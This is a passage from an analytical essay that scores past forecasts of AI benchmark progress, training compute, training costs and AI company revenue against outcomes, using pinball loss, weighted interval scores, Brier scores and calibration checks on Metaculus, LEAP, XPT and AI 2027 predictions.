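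For 2026, she published a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of roughly 40. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, which would grow to 16 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months and to 39 hours if it doubled every four. Her 60% interval therefore covers almost exactly the range between these two growth rates and leaves a 20% chance of anything faster. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she wrote that by early March the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative. It may never resolve precisely because of METR's 16-hour limit.

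She also described ten tasks, five that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five with about a 20% chance. She reviewed them on August 13 with help from two AI models:

- AI had clearly managed two of the likelier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad.
- It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt.
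- Among the unlikelier tasks, she judged that AI had beaten one "in spirit", writing a mathematics paper that a top journal would publish. Some readers doubted that AI agents could explain their results well enough.
- The other six were unclear or unfinished. No AI had organized a wedding for 100 guests, for example.

She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of completed tasks doesn't show this by itself. If each task had a steady chance of happening every month, a calibrated forecaster would have expected 3.8 of the ten to happen by mid-August, and between two and four had. The mathematics results were well ahead of her forecasts, but the logistics and video tasks were roughly on schedule.

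### Scoring a Metaculus distribution

Soon after o3's announcement, the Metaculus community expected far more from FrontierMath than the AI Digest's respondents did. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 forecasters had produced these quartiles by early 2025:

| Level | Forecast | Pinball loss at 40.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.0 | 0.75 × 11.3 = 8.5 |
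| 50% | 65.7 | 0.5 × 25.0 = 12.5 |
| 75% | 78.5 | 0.25 × 37.8 = 9.4 |
| Mean | | 10.1 |

The WIS is twice the mean pinball loss, or 20.3. The width of the 50% interval contributes 4.4 of that and the overprediction penalty 15.9. The community was too optimistic. A forecaster who had named o3's 24% with certainty would have scored better, at 16.7.

If the no-change forecast is instead the 18.7% that o3 reached in Epoch AI's tests, the baseline scores 22.0 and the community narrowly beats it. The result also depends on the baseline when forecasts are scored in log-odds. The community then scores 0.85, against 0.78 for a baseline of 24% and 1.09 for one of 18.7%.

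The forecast is weaker evidence of miscalibration than its poor score suggests. Linear interpolation puts the outcome between the community's 15th and 20th percentiles, depending on whether the lower tail starts at 24 or at 0. Outcomes fall below a calibrated forecaster's 25th percentile one time in four.

Errors in the benchmark may also explain part of the miss. Epoch AI later corrected faults in 42% of the problems. If models had failed every faulty problem, solving 40.7% of all the problems would mean solving about 70% of the sound ones, which is inside the community's 50% interval. Models did solve some faulty problems, so 70% is an upper limit. The outcome to score against is still 40.7%, but the community was probably less overoptimistic about what models could do than the miss suggests.

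A later copy of the same Metaculus page shows 22 forecasters and a last estimate of 42.4%. Much of 2025's progress was public by then, so the estimate's closeness to the actual result is only weak evidence of foresight.

### LEAP's benchmark questions

The table compares the LEAP panel's median forecasts with the latest values. The FrontierMath forecasts are from Murphy and colleagues, the programming forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the time horizons from the institute's spring 2026 survey. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems.

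| Question | Median forecast | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | Experts 33% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |

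Todd gives FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench values that are lower bounds on the final outcomes, so a scorer can already partly assess forecasts for questions that resolve in 2030. If the corrected FrontierMath counts, the 2030 outcome will be between 94% and 100%, so the expert median was too low by 19 to 25 points and the public median by 44 to 50. Only 23% of the experts had a median of 90% or more.

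On the old version, however, the faulty problems may have capped scores as low as 58%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3. That already equals the public's median forecast for 2030, but the experts' 75% could have turned out too high. Whether the experts were too pessimistic or too optimistic therefore depends on the wording of the question, so a scorer should report both readings.

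The programming forecasts were worse, whichever version of the benchmark is used to score them. The panel answered between November 20 and December 20, 2025. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which was the experts' median forecast for 2030. Todd's figure of 53% for the end of 2025 may refer to a different set of problems, since the benchmark's problems keep changing. By either figure, the median forecast for 2026 was too low before 2026 began.

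The test is small enough for luck to matter. A reader pointed out under the Institute's post that it had 15 problems and that each of the four leading models had solved one when the question was written. The experts' median forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. If four models each had a 20% chance on every problem, at least one of them would get five or more right about half the time. Luck could explain much of the jump to 33%, but a score of 53%, or eight correct answers, would be very unlikely without real improvement.

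On METR's 80% time horizon, the public's median was already too low before the survey closed. If the horizon doubles every seven months from the 3 hours 6 minutes METR had measured by then, it will reach 6.7 hours by the end of the year. If it doubles every four months, it will reach about 12 hours. In those cases, the expert and superforecaster medians would be too low by one to two doublings, a large error for forecasts made in April or May, only eight months ahead.

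### Todd's review of himself

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and reviewed his forecasts in October 2026. He counted three outcomes inside his intervals and two outside, both because progress was much faster than he had forecast. He missed on FrontierMath, where he had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and on LiveCodeBench Pro, where he had forecast 23%. He was more optimistic than most of the panel on both.

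The outcomes inside his intervals seem to be the share of work tasks that AI assists, AI revenue, and METR's 80% horizon. Only the work question has a final answer. Most panelists expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. He forecast a horizon of 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9. He considers that forecast on track, but it would be too low again if the horizon kept doubling every four months. He thinks his revenue forecast may turn out too high.

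Todd's review doesn't state the level of his intervals. They are probably 50% intervals, because LEAP normally asks for the 25th and 75th percentiles, and in that case three hits in five is about what a calibrated forecaster would expect. If they were 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer hits only 8% of the time. Either way, five questions are too few to show whether he is calibrated, and the direction of his two misses is more informative.

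A forecast outside the tally fits the same pattern. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. By his account, AI solved one in September 2026, and he calls his forecast "woefully off". Its Brier score is 0.86, where 0 is the best possible score and 1 is the worst.

### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. It contains many numbers but no quantiles. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) therefore measures the "pace of progress" instead. A pace of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario had a company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI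 reached that value in October, after about six months, so the pace for this prediction was roughly a third.

In February 2026 they put the overall pace of the quantitative predictions at about 65%, and a preliminary update in July raised it to about 75%. The figure depends on how one averages:

- Averaging by category of prediction gave 58% to 66%.
- Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider a worse indicator.

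The result also depends on which prediction the forecasters score. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. A no-change forecast would have missed by 2.5 points instead of 10.5. The AI Digest's respondents also overestimated the score on this benchmark.

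None of this measures calibration, because the scenario states one path with no probabilities attached. Todd notes that the path was its writers' most likely one, not their median, and for dates those can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for the wait until some milestone is lognormal, with a median of four years and a standard deviation of 0.6 in logarithms. The most likely wait is then

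$$4 \times e^{-0.6^2} = 2.8 \text{ years}.$$

If the milestone arrives at the median, events have moved at 70% of the pace of the most likely path. Both a calibrated forecaster who published that path and an overconfident one who left no room for slower progress would therefore often find progress running at about the pace Lifland and Kokotajlo report. To tell the two forecasters apart, a scorer needs quantiles, such as those of the distributions behind Kokotajlo's current median of 2029 for full automation of coding and Lifland's of the early 2030s.

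### Did almost everyone underestimate progress?

Todd argues that over the 18 months to October 2026 almost everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. He ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic, followed by AI experts, and says AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The AI Digest survey seems to contradict him, since its medians were close on three of the five benchmarks if SWE-bench Verified, where respondents overestimated progress, is counted as close.

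LEAP's panel represents a wide range of experts, while the AI Digest survey mainly attracted people who already expected human-level AI within a few years. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was above what most of LEAP expected, but below the 40% that the survey's median respondent had forecast for the end of 2025. Superforecasters weren't the most pessimistic group on every question, since their median for METR's 80% horizon was slightly higher than the experts'.

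The forecasts also cover different years. Those for 2025 erred in both directions. Respondents underestimated Cybench and OSWorld, while Cotra, the Metaculus community and *AI 2027* mostly overestimated benchmark progress. By March 2026, even Cotra's time-horizon forecast for that year looked too low. Benchmarks within a year tend to move together, so these forecasts provide about two independent observations, a mixed one for 2025 and one of clear underestimation for 2026.

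The timing of Todd's review biases the count toward underestimates. As with milestones that arrive early, a forecast for the end of 2026 or 2030 can already have proved too low in October 2026 but can't yet have proved too high. The share of forecasts known to be too low will therefore overstate the share that end up too low. This bias doesn't excuse the LiveCodeBench forecasts, which were wrong within days.

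The correction to FrontierMath also inflates the errors. Todd compares 40% at the end of 2025 with 94% in September 2026, but these scores come from different versions of the benchmark. On the old version, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, still well above his forecast of 32%. His forecast was therefore too low on either version, by at least 18 points but not necessarily by 62.

Todd's claim therefore holds well for broad panels forecasting 2026, but poorly for the people who expected the fastest progress in 2025. The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran their survey again for 2026, which should help show whether this difference comes from the year being forecast or from who was forecasting. The survey closed on January 25 and asks about benchmark scores at the end of December. If its forecasts prove consistently too low, then even the kind of forecaster who got 2025 roughly right will have underestimated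 progress in 2026.

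## Scoring forecasts of compute and revenue, and Metaculus's record on AI questions

Benchmark scores are public, but AI companies rarely disclose how much computing a training run used or what it cost. Forecasts of those quantities therefore resolve to an estimate, usually Epoch AI's, which can be further from the truth than the forecast was. Revenue is easier to determine, though the available figures often come from different months.

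### Training compute

In January 2021 Metaculus opened *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), a question with several deadlines. One petaFLOPS-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. For what seems to be the earliest deadline, the outcome was 13,500 petaFLOPS-days, about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The base-10 logarithm of 13,500 is 4.130.

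| Level | Community forecast | Base-10 logarithm | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7,718 | 3.888 | 0.25 × 0.243 = 0.061 |
| 50% | 16,980 | 4.230 | 0.5 × 0.100 = 0.050 |
| 75% | 37,330 | 4.572 | 0.25 × 0.442 = 0.110 |
| Twice the mean | | | 0.147 |

On this scale, the community's score of 0.147 equals that of a single-number forecast that missed by a factor of 1.4. The outcome landed at about the 43rd percentile.

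One copy of the question lists 321,000 as the final result beside the same quartiles. That figure must belong to a later deadline, because the community's baseline score was +26.7, and a forecast that put so little probability near 321,000 would have scored far below zero. Another deadline resolved at 31,700. For the deadline that was still open when forecasting closed in March 2025, Metaculus shows quartiles of 7 million, 72 million and 1.1 billion, so the top of the 50% interval is more than 150 times the bottom.

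### The XPT's cost forecasts

The XPT is a harder test, because its participants could not update after October 2022. They forecast the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports a superforecaster median of $35 million, with 5th and 95th percentiles of $10 million and $70 million. Each figure is the median of individuals' answers, so together they describe a typical superforecaster rather than the pooled group. The median for experts of all kinds in the tournament was $60 million.

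The outcome has at least three possible values. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was $60 million. If that is right, it is a lower bound, because the question covers all runs up to the end of 2024. Metaculus resolved its own question about the most expensive run at $178 million, apparently for 2023. Estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, reach $400 million. That run probably counts, because the XPT's rules included unreleased models and Epoch AI assigns models released up to March 2025 to OpenAI's 2024 compute spending.

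| Outcome | Superforecasters' WIS (base-10 logs) | The same as a factor | Their median was too low by | Experts' median was too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 0.11 | 1.3 | 1.7 times | exactly right |
| $178 million | 0.53 | 3.4 | 5.1 times | 3.0 times |
| $400 million | 0.89 | 7.7 | 11 times | 6.7 times |

The experts' median was closer than the superforecasters' for any outcome above $46 million, so uncertainty about the outcome does not change the ranking. It does change how bad the superforecasters' forecast looks, because $60 million is inside their 90% interval and $178 million is two and a half times their 95th percentile.

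The superforecasters' long-run forecast fared worse. Hadshar calculates that their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling every 8.4 years, which puts the 2050 figure at about $300 million. *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* reports Epoch AI's estimate that xAI spent around $490 million on training Grok 4 in 2025. Adjusting for inflation closes only a small part of that gap.

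In their written reasons, most teams took the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. One team thought costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. Another argued that a shortage of text would hold models back, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. The reasons given also included budget cuts at Meta and Google.

Epoch AI later estimated that the cost of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.1. Two years of growth at that rate from $10 million gives $58 million, so a plain trend forecast would have matched the experts. The forecasters didn't have that estimate, but a well-known 2018 OpenAI post had described much faster growth, so they had reason to expect a steep trend.

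Old data caused much of the error in forecasts of hardware prices. The XPT asked for the lowest retail price of computing power by the end of 2024, and the superforecasters' median works out to $7 \times 10^{17}$ operations per dollar. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already outside their 90% interval. In one team, five of the eight forecasters had used faulty data, and many forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. As a result, some predicted prices for 2024 that were higher than those already available.

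Cotra's 2022 estimate for 2025 was about five times higher than the superforecasters' and closer to the truth. Part of the difference is definitional, because she allowed for the two- to threefold discounts that large buyers get. Her spending forecast was less accurate. Her 2020 report forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, about twice the estimated cost of training Grok 4. That error is still smaller than the superforecasters' error for 2024 under all but the lowest candidate outcome.

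The Metaculus community did well on cost, but had a much shorter period to forecast. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) opened in June 2023, after GPT-4's release. The community's quartiles of $60 million, $128 million and $214 million score 0.14 against the $178 million result, again equivalent to a factor of 1.4. That is a good score for a forecast made within months of the deadline, but it doesn't show that the community would have beaten the XPT's participants in October 2022.

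### When the outcome is an estimate

Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by precision, and it calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". Its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, with a range from $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{26}$, or about a factor of three either way. If the 13,500 in Metaculus's compute question were uncertain by the same factor, the community's score could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.46.

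Cost estimates also depend on what one counts. Epoch AI's 2.4-fold trend covers hardware and energy for the final training run, with the hardware cost spread over its useful life. At cloud rental rates, the same runs cost about twice as much on average. Staff account for 29% to 49% of the total cost of developing a model. Fortune (2024) attributes the wide ranges in Epoch AI's projections partly to how little companies disclose.

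An uncertain outcome also makes calibrated people look overconfident. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for the true figure is normal on a log scale with standard deviation $s$ and is exactly right, and that the estimate used as the outcome has an independent error with standard deviation $e$. The share of 90% intervals that contain the estimate is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\,s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\right) - 1,$$

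where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal. If the two standard deviations are equal, the share is 76%. Whether that counts against the forecaster depends on the question. Someone who agreed to forecast "Epoch AI's estimate as of January 1" should have allowed for its error, and someone who was asked for the true figure should not have.

Uncertainty in compute estimates affects threshold questions most. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model using at least $10^{27}$ operations before June 2027. When the question opened, Epoch AI estimated that the largest model, Grok 4, had used $5 \times 10^{26}$. The threshold is twice that figure, and many compute estimates are uncertain by more than a factor of two, so a revision alone could move a model across the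 threshold in either direction.

Question writers should name the source and date of the estimate in the question, and scorers should evaluate the forecasts against its low, central and high values. If the ranking is the same under all three, as it is for the XPT's cost question, the scorer can report it with some confidence.

### Revenue

Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The predicted dollar gain over the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was 44% of the actual gain, compared with an average of 90% on the five benchmarks. Only 57.7% of the 111 valid 80% intervals contained the outcome, the lowest share for any question in the survey.

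Epoch AI considered several explanations:

- Some respondents may have forecast the whole year's revenue. Of 33 written explanations, though, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year.
- The starting figure was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion.
- Revenue grew about 4.8 times in 2025, while many respondents were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year.

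Epoch AI gives most weight to the growth. How much the old starting figure explains depends on whether respondents noticed its date. The median forecast is 3.4 times the starting figure of $4.7 billion. If respondents thought that figure was from December, applying the same multiple to the correct December figure, $6.4 billion, would have given about $22 billion and removed nearly half of the miss on a log scale. If they knew it was from August, they were forecasting 16 months of growth, and 3.4 times in 16 months is 2.5 times a year. Applying that rate to December's $6.4 billion gives $16 billion, the same as the median forecast, so growth would explain the entire miss.

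The survey's median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. This forecast was too high by a factor of 3.2, a larger error than that of the revenue forecast, which was too low by a factor of 1.9. Yet 73% of the intervals for public concern contained the outcome, so respondents judged their uncertainty better on this question than on revenue.

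Forecasts for 2026 are running low too. Todd reports that LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, and that they had already reached $100 billion by July. Revenue can fall, unlike a record benchmark score, so the July figure isn't a strict lower bound, but a 10% fall in five months is unlikely for companies growing this fast. Even *AI 2027* was too cautious. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

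Todd's own median forecast for frontier AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. Reaching that from $100 billion in July would take growth at roughly the pace of the first half of the year. If his forecast and the superforecasters' cover the same companies, his is closer on a log scale for any outcome above $142 billion, and in dollars for any above $157.5 billion. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.5, so both will probably miss by a wide margin unless revenue lands close to one of them.

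### The questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for forecasters. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. Prieto (2023) scored the Metaculus Prediction, the site's weighted forecast, as it stood when each question closed, and recorded the percentile of that forecast at which each outcome fell.

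| Category | Example | Forecasts of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best scores on text and image tests | Too low |
| Compute | GPU performance per dollar; total power of the TOP500 supercomputers | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new preprints in a subfield | Too high |
| Economy | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, but within chance |

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on all the categories together found no departure from a flat distribution of percentiles. This is not evidence of good calibration, because the categories' biases partly cancel and the test is poor at detecting misses in the tails. When a forecast was too optimistic, meaning the outcome fell below the median, the outcome was below the 10th percentile more than half the time. For a calibrated forecaster, that would happen only one time in five.

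The compute forecasts covered different quantities from those in the XPT, whose participants guessed too low, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Prieto points out that most TOP500 machines run numerical simulations and that some of the fastest have no GPUs, so slow growth in that list is weak evidence about AI training. Preprint counts over six months may likewise depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field.

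The AI forecasts' average log score was 0.701, where zero is the score of a flat forecast over the question's range, and about 70% of them scored above zero. The average for all of Metaculus's resolved numerical questions was 2.17. If these are natural logarithms, the typical AI forecast put about twice as much density on the outcome as a flat forecast would, compared with nearly nine times as much for the typical forecast on the whole site. The AI questions may have been harder, or their ranges narrower, which would make a flat forecast harder to beat. Forecasts on an earlier set of 11 numerical questions, made by a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.766, so the prize money did not obviously improve the forecasts.

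Prieto found no relation between accuracy and the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100, probably past the point where extra people help much. Prieto also found no relation between accuracy and the time from a question's closing to its resolution, but this result probably doesn't rule out a large effect. The 95% interval runs from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit is a day, as seems likely, a year's delay could worsen the score by 0.7, as much as the whole average score.

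### Metaculus's own analysis

In 2023, Metaculus analyzed a broader set of AI questions, 88 numerical and 64 yes-or-no, in response to a claim that its AI forecasts were near chance.

The Community Prediction's average CRPS on the numerical questions was 0.096, the same score a forecaster would get by naming a single value with certainty and missing by 9.6% of the question's range. A forecaster with this average score whose distributions were normal and perfectly calibrated would have 90% intervals covering more than half of the range, so the forecasts were informative but far from precise.

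Metaculus compared this with a flat forecast, which scored 0.172. On a range from 0 to 1, a flat forecast scores $(y - \frac12)^2 + \frac{1}{12}$ for an outcome $y$, which averages one sixth if outcomes are spread evenly. The outcomes were therefore about as far from the middle of their ranges as evenly spread outcomes would be. The community beat the flat forecast by 44%, but a baseline that extrapolated recent trends would have been much harder to beat.

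On the yes-or-no questions, the community's Brier score was 0.207, against 0.25 for always answering 50%, an advantage of 17%. Metaculus concluded that forecasters did better on numerical questions, but the raw scores can't support that conclusion. Although both scores run from 0 to 1, a yes-or-no question has one threshold, which its writer usually places where the answer is in doubt, while the CRPS covers every threshold in the range, including many with obvious answers. Doubling the range of a numerical question by adding impossible values would halve its CRPS, even though forecasters knew no more than before. The percentage advantages are a fairer comparison, but they also depend on the choice of range, because a wider range makes the flat forecast worse.

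A calibrated forecaster who said 71% or 29% on every question would expect a Brier score of 0.207, the same as the community's. With 64 independent questions forecast this way, the standard error is about 0.024, so the community's score is 1.8 standard errors better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. The community probably did better than chance, but Metaculus's description, "far better", is generous. The evidence is stronger for the Metaculus Prediction, which scored 0.182.

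To check calibration, Metaculus grouped the yes-or-no forecasts by stated probability and drew a 50% interval around the share of each group that resolved yes. About half of the intervals crossed the line of perfect calibration, as expected from a well-calibrated community. In a simulation that assumed the community was perfectly calibrated, its score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Neither result rules out substantial errors. If the 64 questions fell evenly into ten groups, each would hold about six, and the 50% interval for a group of 70% forecasts would extend 13 percentage points either way. Metaculus says it lacks the data to show whether the community is well or badly calibrated.

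These checks concern only the yes-or-no questions. On the numerical ones, Metaculus's explanation of its log scores suggested overconfidence in the worst cases, and Prieto's count of outcomes below the 10th percentile also suggests overconfidence. Both analyses end in mid-2023, and most of the questions resolved by then had come due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The Metaculus community's numerical results since then are mixed. Its 2023 forecast of training costs was about right, its 2022 forecast for MATH in mid-2025 was too low, and its forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was too high, with a median of 65.7% against an outcome of 40.7%.
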